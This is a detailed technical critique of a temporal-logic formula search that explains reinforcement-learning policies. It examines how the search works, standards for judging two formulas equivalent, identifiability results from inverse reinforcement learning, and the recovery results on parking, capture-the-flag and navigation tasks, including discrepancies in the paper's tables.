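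The rules can pick different winners. Suppose three replicates of the ground-truth formula have weighted divergences of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and three replicates of a catch-all formula have 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. Choosing by utility gives 0.10 for the ground-truth formula and 0.05 for the catch-all, so the catch-all wins even though its average is 0.32. Taking the best replicate favors formulas whose replicates vary more, and replicates of weak formulas should vary the most because so many different policies satisfy those formulas. The entropy rule can also pick a replicate that happens to match the target closely, but it doesn't choose replicates for their resemblance to the target.

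The paper doesn't say which rule produced the results. With a single replicate, the rules give the same result. With three, the experimenter should state the rule and preferably report all three scores, which would also show how much scores vary between training runs.

### Moving from one formula to the next

The search starts from a random formula and evaluates its neighbours, the formulas whose rows differ from it by one bit. With three predicates there are 11 bits to flip, but fewer than 11 neighbours. From the row for the parking formula in the table above, one flip empties the task clause and isn't allowed. Two flips change nothing, because a single predicate has no need of groups or a normal form. Three flips all lead to the same formula, with ∨ in place of ∧ in the constraint clause. The 11 flips produce 6 different neighbours:

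- F(¬goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall)
- F(goal) ∧ G(other car ∧ ¬wall)
- F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ wall)
- F(goal ∨ ¬other car) ∧ G(¬wall)
- F(goal ∧ ¬wall) ∧ G(¬other car)
- F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∨ ¬wall)

If the best neighbour has a higher utility than the current formula, this greedy local search moves there and repeats the process. It can reach any formula in principle, but it can also get stuck at a local optimum, a formula with a higher utility than all its neighbours but not the highest overall. For example, the search has to move one predicate at a time to get from F(other car) ∧ G(goal ∧ ¬wall) to F(goal) ∧ G(other car ∧ ¬wall), and the formula in between may have a lower utility than the starting one.

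Yuasa and colleagues added three ways out:

1. Expansion. If no neighbour is better, the program takes each neighbour, flips its last two bits (the normal forms), and evaluates the results.
2. Extension. If that fails too, the program takes the best of the formulas it has just evaluated, although they are worse than the current one, and evaluates their neighbours. It does this for up to three formulas and moves as soon as it finds something better than the current formula. If it finds nothing, the search ends.
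3. Restarts. The whole search runs again from other random formulas, ten times in an earlier version of the paper, with at most 10 moves per search. The final answer is the formula with the highest utility across all the runs.

In an ablation study, the search failed to find the target formula when any one of expansion, extension, or the weights was removed. This is limited evidence that the search needs all three, because only 2 of the 10 capture-the-flag searches succeeded in the earlier version of the paper. If each search has a 20% chance of success, ten in a row will fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) even with nothing removed.

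A return filter is also meant to remove formulas that are impossible to satisfy, such as the 48 parking candidates that are violated at the start. After training a candidate policy, the program runs it for 200 episodes and drops the formula if the average return (total reward per episode) is 0.05 or less. The filter does not remove catch-alls, which are the easiest formulas to satisfy. At step 0 of the example episode, F(¬goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∨ ¬wall) earns a reward of 5.0, while the ground-truth formula can never earn more than 1 on arrival.

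The filter might even remove the correct formula. With the dense reward and β = 0.1, the successful five-step episode above totals −1.4, well below 0.05. Yuasa and colleagues recovered the parking formula, so their settings must have avoided this problem, but a different β or different units might not. In a recovery test, the experimenter knows the ground-truth formula and can check beforehand that a policy trained on it passes the filter.

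Chance can also mislead the search at any step, because each score comes from only a few training runs. The earlier version of the paper lists a capture-the-flag search that ended at a formula with the correct constraint clause and the task clause F(¬red agent at blue flag ∨ blue agent at red flag). Almost any behavior satisfies this task clause, since it is true whenever the red agent starts away from the blue flag. The ground-truth formula differs by only one bit, with ∧ in place of that ∨, and it scored much better in other searches. Perhaps its policy trained badly in this search and scored poorly or failed the filter, or the search ran out of moves. A log of every candidate's score and return would make it possible to tell which happened.

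### The cost of a search

Evaluating a formula requires at least one complete training run, even if the filter then rejects the formula. With three replicates per formula, the search that examined 52 formulas would have needed 156 runs. The earlier version of the paper used 50,000 simulated steps per run for capture-the-flag, which would bring the total to 7.8 million steps. Ten searches of this size would need around 1,500 runs.

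Some of these runs are avoidable. A program can check the constraint clause at the starting states before training, which would rule out half of the parking candidates with almost no computation. The candidate policies also don't depend on the target, so an experimenter who trains several targets from different seeds can compare them all with the same set of candidates.

For three predicates, it may be better to train on every candidate formula than to search. In the robot-navigation task, which also has 96 candidates, Yuasa and colleagues list eight searches for the target trained on a formula. Each covered between 22% and 30% of the candidates, and together they made about 197 evaluations. Unless the searches shared their policies, training once on each of the 96 candidates would have taken about half as many evaluations. It would also have ranked all the candidates and avoided the risk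 of getting stuck at a local optimum.

That becomes impractical as the number of predicates grows. By the same direct count as before, there are 96 candidates for three predicates, 1,408 for four and 15,360 for five. The number of bits to flip rises only from 11 to 14 to 17, so a local search still has few enough neighbours to evaluate at each step, but it covers a shrinking share of the space. Yuasa and colleagues list this exponential growth among the method's limitations, along with its reliance on predicates that the user has to choose.

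## When two formulas count as the same answer

When a search ends, the experimenter has to decide whether the formula it returned matches the ground-truth formula. Requiring identical text would reject some formulas that agree with the ground truth on every episode the car could drive. There are at least four standards of match, ranging from identical text to identical optimal policies. The experimenter should choose one before the search, because a looser standard accepts more candidates, which makes a lucky match more likely.

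### Four standards of match

The strictest standard is identical text. A program can check this by putting the predicates in a fixed order and then comparing strings, so that ¬wall ∧ ¬other car matches ¬other car ∧ ¬wall. The program shouldn't compare the rows of bits used in the search, because several rows can encode the same formula. Identical text is a good standard for checking that a reimplementation reproduces an earlier result. In a recovery test, it works as a first check, and a mismatch only means the formulas need further comparison.

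Two formulas are logically equivalent if they have the same truth value on every sequence of states, including sequences the environment could never produce. For example, G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall) is equivalent to G(¬(other car ∨ wall)). For LTL in general, a program can convert both formulas to automata and search for a sequence that satisfies only one of them. For satisfiable formulas of the form F(φF) ∧ G(φG), it is enough to compare their truth tables for φG and for φF ∧ φG. If both tables match, the formulas are equivalent on finite episodes. With three predicates, each table has only eight rows.

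Counting logically equivalent formulas as the same answer makes little difference to the search by Yuasa and colleagues, because every predicate appears exactly once in each candidate and no two of the 96 parking candidates are logically equivalent. It matters more for methods that can generate formulas freely. Logical equivalence is also the right standard when someone plans to use the formula in another environment, because it doesn't depend on the environment.

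A looser standard counts two formulas as the same if every episode the environment can produce, under any policy, satisfies both or neither. The standard includes every policy because a catch-all formula can agree with the ground truth on all of the target's own episodes. In a small finite environment, a program can run both automata alongside the environment and search every reachable combination of states for a disagreement. In a continuous environment like the parking task, the experimenter can only look for counterexamples, using random policies, bad policies and policies trained to satisfy one formula while violating the other. A single disagreement shows that the formulas differ by this standard. If 1,000 independent episodes contain none, the disagreement rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for the policies that produced them. This standard suits a formula used to sort episodes into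 successes and failures, such as a monitor for the same car park.

The loosest of the four standards is that both formulas have the same optimal policies. In a small environment, a program can compute the optimal policies for each formula and compare them. In a larger one, the experimenter can train several policies on each formula and test all of them on both. If the policies trained on the returned formula and those trained on the ground truth satisfy each formula equally often, the test has found no difference. Training one policy on each isn't enough, because a formula can have many optimal policies. This standard is suitable when the formula only has to predict or reproduce good behaviour in the same environment.

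*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives an example where the choice of standard reverses the result. A simulated vacuum robot was given the formula G((X vacuum) U roomClean), where X means "next" and U means "until". The formula roughly means "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The method looked for short formulas that the robot's behaviour violated less than random behaviour would. In all 20 repetitions, its best formulas included G(roomClean), "the room is always clean", and never the actual formula. The room starts dirty, so no episode satisfies G(roomClean), but a robot that tries to violate it for as little time as possible behaves exactly like the original. The method therefore failed in every repetition if the formulas must have identical text, but succeeded in every repetition if they only have to produce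 identical behaviour, at least for the one starting situation in the data.

### Two parking formulas that accept the same episodes

The parking candidates include a pair with the same problem:

- the ground-truth formula, F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall)
- a rearranged formula, F(goal ∧ ¬other car) ∧ G(¬wall)

The rearranged formula requires the car to be clear of the other car only at the moment it parks. If an episode ends as soon as the car reaches its spot or hits the other car, and the "other car" predicate is true exactly when the two cars collide, then the two formulas accept the same episodes.

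One direction of the equivalence holds in any environment. Every episode that satisfies the ground-truth formula also satisfies the rearranged one, because if the car reaches the goal at some step and never touches the other car, then at that step it is both at the goal and clear of the other car.

The other direction depends on when episodes end. Suppose an episode satisfies the rearranged formula, and let t be the step at which the car is at the goal and clear of the other car. There is no collision before t, because a collision would have ended the episode, and none at t, because the cars are clear of each other. There are no steps after t, because reaching the goal ends the episode. The car therefore never hits the other car, so the episode also satisfies the ground-truth formula.

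Both ending rules are necessary. If episodes continued after parking, the other car could hit the parked car, which would violate only the ground-truth formula. If they continued after a collision, the car could bump the other car and then park.

The assumption about the predicate may well be false in the parking task, where "other car" means a distance below 3 units. If the car can come that close without crashing, the formulas give different results. For example, if the car in the earlier five-step episode comes within 2.8 units of the other car and still parks, the episode violates the ground truth but satisfies the rearranged formula. An experimenter can test the assumption by counting such near misses.

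Where the assumption holds, the rearranged formula is a complete success by the same-episodes standard, but exact-match scoring would still count it as a failure. The two formulas differ in text, and they also differ in logical meaning because the environment's rules for ending an episode appear in neither formula.

The overlap can be larger still. Suppose that "wall" also marks exactly the collision that ends an episode, that the car starts clear of everything, and that it can't arrive and crash at the same step. Parking at all then implies that the car has hit nothing, so the constraint clause is redundant. At least six of the 96 candidates accept the same episodes:

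- F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall)
- F(goal ∧ ¬other car) ∧ G(¬wall)
- F(goal ∧ ¬wall) ∧ G(¬other car)
- F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∨ ¬wall)
- F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∨ wall)
- F(goal) ∧ G(other car ∨ ¬wall)

A random guess would then be right at least six times in 96 instead of once, so any chance baseline has to use the higher rate.

### Same episodes, different rewards

The search may still be able to distinguish the ground-truth and rearranged formulas, because they give different rewards for a crash. Both give the same reward for parking. They also give the same dense reward while the car is driving safely, since the condition for moving from "driving" to "parked" is goal ∧ ¬other car ∧ ¬wall in both automata.

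Suppose the crash registers at a distance of 2.8 units from the other car, with the goal 7 units away and the nearest wall 5 units away. Under the ground-truth formula, the automaton enters its trap and the reward is −0.2. Under the rearranged formula, the automaton stays in "driving", so the sparse reward is 0 and the dense reward, with β = 0.1, is −0.6. With the dense reward, the penalty for this crash is therefore three times as large under the rearranged formula, even though that formula has no constraint on the other car.

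These differences can change which policy is best. One example uses the sparse reward, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 0.4 for parking. A short route arrives at step 10 but has an 8% chance of a crash at step 5. A detour always arrives safely at step 12.

| Expected discounted reward | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth formula | 0.208 | 0.216 |
| Rearranged formula | 0.220 | 0.216 |

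A car trained on the ground-truth formula should therefore take the detour, and one trained on the rearranged formula should take the short route, even though both formulas count the same episodes as successes. Two formulas that accept the same episodes always have the same optimal policies if "optimal" means the highest chance of satisfying the formula, but they may not if it means the highest reward from robustness margins.

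Even logically equivalent formulas can give different rewards. F(goal) and F(goal ∧ (wall ∨ ¬wall)) are equivalent because every state satisfies wall ∨ ¬wall. Suppose the car arrives with a margin of 0.4 on "goal", 4.1 units from a wall. The first formula gives a reward of 0.4. Unless the program simplifies the condition first, the second gives only 0.1, because that is the margin of wall ∨ ¬wall.

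The ground-truth formula might therefore score better on weighted KL divergence because its crash penalty matches the one used to train the target. That would be a real difference between the policies, but it wouldn't show that avoiding the other car belongs in the constraint clause. This could be checked by training new targets and candidates with a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, and ending the episode at the same events for both formulas. Formulas that accept the same episodes would then have identical rewards, so if a consistent gap disappeared, it must have come from the robustness rewards.

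### What a policy can reveal about its objective

These examples reflect a general limit on what anyone can learn from behaviour. An objective is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every other objective. Most of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that maximises it.

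Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the condition is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward in each state, P_π contains the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a contains those for taking action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives each state's value, which is the expected discounted reward from that state on. The inequality therefore requires that no other action leads to next states with a higher average value than the policy's action does.

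Many rewards satisfy this condition. Any positive multiple of a solution R is also a solution, as is the sum of two solutions. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it for every policy. This is the reward version of a catch-all formula, which every behaviour satisfies, because neither gives the agent a reason to prefer one behaviour over another.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward. It groups together all rewards that would produce the same data, since no amount of that data can distinguish them. Three of its results are particularly relevant here.

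| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of a maximum-entropy policy | Potential-based shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that keep each action's expected reward the same |
| Unlimited episodes from a maximum-entropy policy | The same, plus all rewards for transitions the agent can never reach |

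A maximum-entropy policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. It reveals more than an ordinary optimal policy because its probabilities show how much better one action is than another. If Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the bonus for later randomness, and β now stands for how strongly the policy favours better actions, then

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = β[Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)]

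If a car turns left with probability 0.90 and drives straight with probability 0.05, the log probabilities differ by about 2.9, so turning left is worth 2.9/β more than driving straight. An ordinary optimal policy might show only that turning left is best.

This is encouraging for the parking test, because Yuasa and colleagues trained the parking policies with soft actor-critic, which includes such a bonus for randomness. However, the theory assumes perfect optimisation and a finite set of states and actions. It also implies that the scale of the reward affects the policy. At β = 1, an agent choosing between actions worth 0.4 and 0 takes the better one about 60% of the time. If the values are 4 and 0, this rises to 98%. Changing the units of distance could change the policy in this way without changing which episodes satisfy the formula.

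Restricting the search to 96 formulas removes much of the ambiguity, because a shaped version of one formula's reward will usually not be another candidate's reward. But the restriction can't distinguish between candidates whose rewards lead to the same policy.

The result also depends on how the method uses the data. In another task by Kasenberg and Scheutz, an agent keeps trying to reach a good state, but each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time. The correct formula is G(good). When the method used only the states the agent visited, it found this formula in 2 of 20 runs and usually favored a formula that is always false. When it also used the agent's actions, it found the correct formula in all 20 runs.

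### Recovering a reward machine

A formula with several stages adds another difficulty, because the observer doesn't see which stage the agent has reached. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies this problem for reward machines. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads a label for each environment state, such as "room A", and outputs rewards. The paper calls the machine's own states nodes to distinguish them from environment states.

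Their observer knows the environment and its labels but sees neither the rewards nor the current node. It is given an optimal maximum-entropy policy's action probabilities for each environment state and label history. If two histories lead to the same environment state but different action probabilities, they must have led to different nodes. The algorithm collects all such pairs, uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes, and then infers the rewards with inverse reinforcement learning.

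This recovers a machine policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that its optimal policy gives the same action probabilities after every possible history in that environment. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of nodes. This length suffices because two machines running alongside the environment have at most |S|u² joint states. Any longer history must visit one of these twice, so cutting out the loop gives a shorter history with the same result.

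In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. In a patrol task with 16 environment states and four nodes, the bound is a history length of 256, but histories of length 6 left only six possible machine structures, all of which were the true one with its nodes renamed.

A block-stacking task went less well. The robot had to build arrangement a and then b without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. After success it received a reward of 1 forever, and after passing through d it eventually got stuck with a reward of 0 forever. In both cases its actions no longer affected the reward, so it acted at random. The histories "a, then b" and "a, then d, then b" therefore led to identical behaviour, although the first was a success and the second a failure. More than 1,000 machine structures with up to four nodes fitted the data. With a limit of three nodes, the algorithm found a single structure,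 up to renaming, that explained the policy equally well.

The parking automaton has the same feature. Its "parked" and "violated" states have different meanings, but if entering either one ends the episode, the car never acts in them. The difference can show in the policy only through what the car does beforehand, such as steering towards its spot and away from the other car.

*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) discusses two other criteria for a correct machine. The first selects the smallest machine that reproduces the observed rewards, and the second selects the machine whose optimal policy earns the most reward. The second is closer to the same-optimal-policies standard and has the same practical drawback, because it requires finding an optimal policy for every machine compared.

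### Adding a second environment

Two objectives that are indistinguishable in one environment might be distinguishable in another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing two maximum-entropy agents with the same reward is enough to identify that reward up to an added constant, provided that the agents' discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a suitable way.

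Counting equations shows why this is plausible. Suppose an environment has 16 states and 4 actions, with a separate reward for each state and action. One policy gives 64 equations, one for each action probability, but there are 80 unknowns (64 rewards and 16 state values). A policy from a second environment with the same rewards adds 64 equations and only 16 unknowns, for a total of 128 equations and 96 unknowns. Some of the equations may be redundant, so two environments aren't always enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for when two are enough.

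Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if episodes never end, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. In the parking task, adding a positive constant to the reward for each driving step would favour longer episodes, so it could change the best policy.

The second environment has to change the rules for when an episode ends, because the proof above used only those rules. Changing the other car's speed or starting position would never make the ground-truth and rearranged formulas accept different episodes, but letting the car continue after a collision would. Even then, the optimal policies might be the same if the car can easily avoid contact. A better test would be a car park where the other car blocks the only route but the agent can push it aside. A car trained on the rearranged formula should push past and park, which would not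 satisfy the ground-truth formula.

The experimenter must also train a new target on the ground-truth formula in the second environment, rather than move the old one there, because these theorems assume that each agent is optimal in its own environment. The old car was never trained on what happens after a collision, so its behavior from that point may be poor evidence of its training formula. The search can then score each candidate in both environments and look for one that matches both targets.

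The experimenter can also use earlier results to choose later environments, as in the repeated experiments of *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest a similar approach for formulas, in which the learner gives the demonstrator new or altered environments. This resembles methods that use queries to tell formulas apart.

A match in one environment doesn't guarantee a match in another. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. A reward that fits the old environment's data perfectly can give an action any expected reward wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. A finite list of formulas leaves less freedom, but the rearranged parking formula could still pass every test in the original car park and allow a collision in the new one.

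## Recovery results in three simulated environments

Yuasa and colleagues ran the recovery test on a capture-the-flag game, the parking task and a robot-navigation task. In all three, the formula with the lowest weighted KL divergence was exactly the ground-truth formula. But each was the best result from 8 or 10 separate searches, and 15 of the 26 searches ended at a wrong formula.

| | Capture-the-flag | Parking | Robot navigation |
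|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that returned the ground truth | 2 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Divergence of the ground truth | 8.00×10⁻⁸ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lowest divergence of a wrong answer | 1.46×10⁻⁷ | 4.61×10⁻⁴ | 2.64×10⁻⁴ |
| Share of candidates evaluated per search | 7–11% | 27–45% | 22–30% |

### The three tasks

Capture-the-flag takes place on a 10×10 grid with obstacles. The blue agent, whose policy is the target, sees the whole board and has five actions: stay, up, down, left and right. The red agent follows fixed rules. It takes the shortest path to the border of its territory and then moves randomly within the border region. A quarter of the time it takes a random action instead. The game ends when either agent captures the other's flag or the blue agent dies.

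The four predicates are distances with thresholds:

- "blue at flag": the blue agent is less than 1 unit from the red flag
- "red at flag": the red agent is less than 1 unit from the blue flag
- "contact": the two agents are less than 1.5 units apart
- "home": the blue agent is less than 1 unit from its own territory

On a grid, a distance below 1 means the same cell, and a distance below 1.5 also includes the eight cells around it. The ground-truth formula is

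F(blue at flag ∧ ¬red at flag) ∧ G(¬contact ∨ home)

The blue agent must be at the red flag at some step while the red agent is not at the blue flag. At every step, the blue agent must either keep clear of the red agent or be in its home territory. This exception makes sense because contact there can kill only the red agent, while contact in red territory can kill the blue agent.

The parking policy chooses a steering angle between −45° and 45° and an acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s². In an earlier version of the paper, the car starts in the middle of the car park, facing a random direction. The other car starts at one of four points to the left or right and drives straight across, with a new random acceleration at every step. The policy acts five times a second for at most 50 seconds, so an episode has up to 250 actions. The ground-truth formula is F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall).

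In the navigation task, a robot with continuous states and actions has to reach a goal without entering hazard areas or touching vases:

F(goal) ∧ G(¬hazard ∧ ¬vase)

This is the parking formula with different predicates. The three environments therefore test only two patterns of formula, and the results are little evidence of whether the search could recover other patterns, such as a task clause that contains "or".

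Yuasa and colleagues trained the capture-the-flag policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained the parking policies using soft actor-critic (SAC) with hindsight experience replay, which lets the agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the place it reached as the goal. In the earlier version of the paper, they trained two policies on each capture-the-flag and parking formula and used the higher-entropy one as the target. This could make the test slightly harder, because the weighted score relies on states where the target strongly prefers an action.

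### Capture-the-flag

The ten searches returned nine different formulas.

| Formula returned | Divergence |
|---|---|
| F(blue at flag ∧ ¬red at flag) ∧ G(¬contact ∨ home), the ground truth (two searches) | 8.00×10⁻⁸ |
| F(¬home) ∧ G((¬contact ∧ blue at flag) ∨ ¬red at flag) | 1.46×10⁻⁷ |
| F(blue at flag) ∧ G((¬home ∧ ¬red at flag) ∨ ¬contact) | 7.42×10⁻⁷ |
| F(¬home ∧ ¬red at flag) ∧ G(¬blue at flag ∨ ¬contact) | 1.57×10⁻⁶ |
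| F(¬red at flag ∨ blue at flag) ∧ G(¬contact ∨ home) | 5.95×10⁻⁶ |
| F(contact) ∧ G(¬home ∨ (¬blue at flag ∧ ¬red at flag)) | 1.18×10⁻⁵ |
| F(contact ∧ ¬blue at flag) ∧ G(home ∨ ¬red at flag) | 1.18×10⁻⁵ |
| F(red at flag ∨ ¬home) ∧ G(¬contact ∨ blue at flag) | 1.62×10⁻⁵ |
| F(¬contact ∨ ¬red at flag) ∧ G(home ∨ blue at flag) | 8.52×10⁻⁵ |

Only one of the eight wrong formulas requires the blue agent to reach the red flag, and it isn't the runner-up. The red agent spends its time at its own border, so it should rarely or never reach the blue flag, which makes the runner-up's constraint clause true almost automatically. The remaining requirement is to leave home at some point, which an agent could satisfy by stepping over the border and stopping there.

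This formula is close to a catch-all, which the weighted divergence is supposed to penalise, yet its divergence is only 1.8 times that of the ground truth. This may be because an agent heading for the red flag and an agent that only has to leave home choose similar actions while they are at home. Without the scores of the separate replicates, it's hard to tell whether the order of the top two would stay the same after another round of training.

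The third formula in the table has the right task but reverses the exception. It allows contact only when the blue agent is away from home, where contact can kill it. A policy trained on this formula would have a reason to avoid contact there anyway, since a dead agent can't reach the flag. That may be why the policy still resembles the target.

The red agent's habits also make part of the ground truth hard to recover. If "red at flag" is almost never true, the target's behaviour contains little evidence about where that predicate belongs. Moving it into the constraint clause gives

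F(blue at flag) ∧ G(¬red at flag ∧ (¬contact ∨ home))

This version accepts the same episodes as the ground truth, because the game ends if the red agent captures the blue flag. None of the ten searches returned it, so counting it as correct would not raise the number of successes.

### Parking

The five failed parking searches ended at three different formulas.

| Formula returned | Searches | Divergence |
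|---|---|---|
| F(goal) ∧ G(¬other car ∧ ¬wall), the ground truth | 3 | 0.00 |
| F(other car) ∧ G(¬goal ∨ ¬wall) | 2 | 4.61×10⁻⁴ |
| F(wall) ∧ G(¬goal ∨ other car) | 1 | 6.40×10⁻⁴ |
| F(¬other car ∧ wall) ∧ G(¬goal) | 2 | 7.35×10⁻⁴ |

None of the wrong formulas requires the car to park, and the last one forbids it. A single search would have had a better than even chance of returning an explanation that omits the main thing the car learned to do. Evaluating more candidates didn't guarantee success. One search evaluated 43 of the 96 candidates and returned the runner-up, while another found the ground truth after 28. A stuck search can evaluate many formulas during expansion and extension without finding a better one.

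Yuasa and colleagues interpret the runner-up as describing the target's occasional collisions with the other car, and add that the car avoids the walls.

An episode ending in such a collision satisfies the runner-up formula, but the formula could still fail to describe what the target is trying to do. The score compares action probabilities in randomly sampled states, regardless of how episodes end. A car trained on F(other car) has a reason to drive towards the other car, while the target should steer away from it.

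The runner-up also doesn't require the car to avoid walls. G(¬goal ∨ ¬wall) only forbids being in the parking spot and near a wall at the same time, so a car that drove along a wall without ever parking would satisfy it. And if wrong answers describe real failures, F(¬other car ∧ wall) ∧ G(¬goal) should mean that the car sometimes runs into walls, which conflicts with the claim that it avoids them. A simpler explanation seems to be that all five searches got stuck at local optima. To test the collision reading, one could make the other car's movements predictable, train a new target that no longer collides, and see whether the same formula still comes second.

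The divergences are also puzzlingly small. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. A divergence of 7.35×10⁻⁴ therefore corresponds to a distance of about 0.04 standard deviations. If this value is taken literally, a car trained never to enter its parking spot would steer and accelerate almost exactly like one trained to park.

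The program may divide by the number of sampled states once more than the published formula does. With 5,000 states, the true divergence would then be about 3.7, or a distance of 2.7 standard deviations, which is much easier to believe. This is only a guess, and an extra constant factor wouldn't change the ranking. But if the published values are correct, the search is choosing between policies that hardly differ on the states it samples.

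### Robot navigation

Recovery was most successful in the navigation environment, where six of eight searches returned the ground truth. The other two returned F(¬vase) ∧ G(goal ∨ ¬hazard), with a divergence of 2.64×10⁻⁴. A robot that starts away from the vases satisfies F(¬vase) immediately and then only has to stay out of the hazards, so it could stand still.

Moving "goal" into the task clause takes one bit flip, and the expansion step tries the result with the other connective. The two failed searches should therefore have evaluated F(goal ∧ ¬vase) ∧ G(¬hazard) before stopping, unless they reached their limit on moves. That formula specifies nearly the same behaviour as the ground truth. If the searches did evaluate it, either its policy matched the target less well than the policy for a formula that permits standing still, or the return filter removed it.

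### What the repeated searches add

The method succeeds in all three environments because it keeps the formula with the lowest divergence across all its searches. One search that reaches the ground truth is enough, provided no other search finds a formula with lower divergence. At the observed success rates, a 95% chance of at least one success would take 14 searches for capture-the-flag, 7 for parking and 3 for navigation. These estimates are rough. Two successes in ten searches for capture-the-flag are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 3%, which would require around 100 searches.

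In all three environments, the ground truth was also the formula that the searches returned most often, though in capture-the-flag only two searches returned it, compared with one for each other formula. Agreement between searches is useful when nobody knows the right answer, because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the top two scores.

The searches may not be independent tests of the scores. Whenever two parking or navigation searches returned the same formula, its divergence was the same to three digits. Training runs with different random seeds would normally give slightly different values, so the searches probably either shared trained policies or reused seeds. If so, restarting the search shows how much the starting formula matters, but not whether the ground truth would score best again after fresh training.

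### Where the text and tables disagree

According to the text of the April 2025 version of the paper, navigation searches 1–8 all found the target formula, but in the table only searches 1–6 did. Six is the safer count to cite because the table lists the formula and divergence for each search.

For capture-the-flag, the text describes F(blue at flag) ∧ G((¬home ∧ ¬red at flag) ∨ ¬contact) as the second-best result and attributes it to Search 6. The table lists this formula under Search 4 and gives Search 3 a lower divergence, so Search 3 is the actual runner-up. Its formula requires little more than leaving home, whereas the one in the text requires capturing the flag. The text therefore makes the method's near misses look more sensible than they were.

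The wrong search numbers probably come from reordering the table. In the earlier version, the formula discussed in the text was Search 6, although Search 8 already had a lower divergence. The successful parking searches were numbers 1, 5 and 7 in that version, but Yuasa and colleagues' poster lists them as 1, 2 and 3. Reordering would also explain why a figure tracing one capture-the-flag search is labeled Search 2 in the text but Search 5 in its caption.

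These inconsistencies are in the version that Yuasa and colleagues posted in April 2025, after the journal article appeared in December 2024. The abstract on their project page for the journal article lists all three environments, while the one on the preprint's listing still mentions only capture-the-flag and parking.

### The ablation

Yuasa and colleagues report that, in their ablation study, the search failed without extension, without expansion or with equal weights. They give this result in a single sentence, without success counts or divergences. On their poster, they present it as confirmation that every part of the algorithm matters.

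Removing extension or expansion limits which formulas the search can reach but doesn't change their scores. Equal weights do change the scores, so they could make a wrong formula the best match. This is unlikely in parking or navigation if the ground truth's divergence of 0.00 is an exact zero. KL divergence can't be negative, so a weighted average of zero means that the policies agree in every state with a positive weight. The average would stay at zero if those weights changed, and no other formula could do better. A failure with equal weights would then have to come from the path the search took. In capture-the-flag, where the ground truth leads by a factor of 1.8, the weights could plausibly change which formula matches best.

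A more informative ablation would take little compute for the tasks with three predicates. The experimenter could train policies for all 96 candidates once, store their scores under both weightings, and rerun the search from every possible starting formula without further training. This would give an exact success rate for each version of the algorithm on that set of policies and show whether equal weights change the best formula.

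### Later work

No replication of these three tests seems to have been published as of October 2026. In a later paper on weighted signal temporal logic, accepted in January 2026, Yuasa and colleagues cite the 2024 search and note that it can't show when some predicates matter more than others. Their new method, TLNet, learns a weight for each predicate from labelled episodes instead of comparing action probabilities. They also test whether TLNet gives similar explanations across training seeds, which would be useful to measure for the 2024 search too.

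TLNet first removes predicates that behave similarly in the target's episodes and the comparison episodes. In capture-the-flag, it might well remove "red at flag", because the red agent rarely reaches the flag. The resulting explanation would be shorter and probably just as informative, but it could not match the ground-truth formula exactly.

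## Controls against recovery by chance or by construction

A search can return the right formula for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the search. It might evaluate so many candidates that it finds the ground truth by luck, or the experimenter might have made the target so similar to one of the candidates that a match was almost certain. Both are real possibilities for the 11 of 26 searches that succeeded across the three tasks.

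### How often a random sample would succeed

A program with no search strategy could pick candidates at random, train a policy on each, and return the formula with the lowest divergence. If the ground truth always scores best when evaluated, this program recovers it whenever the sample includes it. Sampling 30% of the candidates would therefore succeed 30% of the time.

Yuasa and colleagues don't compare their search with a random one, but they list the share of candidates that each search evaluated, which is enough to calculate a baseline. The sum of the shares is the expected number of successes for random samples of the same sizes. For the eight navigation searches, this is

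0.218 + 0.302 + 0.260 + 0.292 + 0.219 + 0.240 + 0.250 + 0.271 = 2.052

| | Parking | Capture-the-flag | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Sum of the shares | 267.7% | 82.7% | 205.2% |
| Expected successes with random samples | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Observed successes | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that random samples do at least as well | 53% | 20% | 0.5% |

The last row assumes that the searches are independent and gives each one the average share for its task.

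In parking, the search did no better than expected from random sampling. In navigation it did much better, so the scores of wrong formulas probably helped it find the right one. The capture-the-flag result is less clear. If the space contains 1,408 formulas rather than the published 640, the expected number of successes from random sampling falls to about 0.4, and the chance of two or more falls to 5%.

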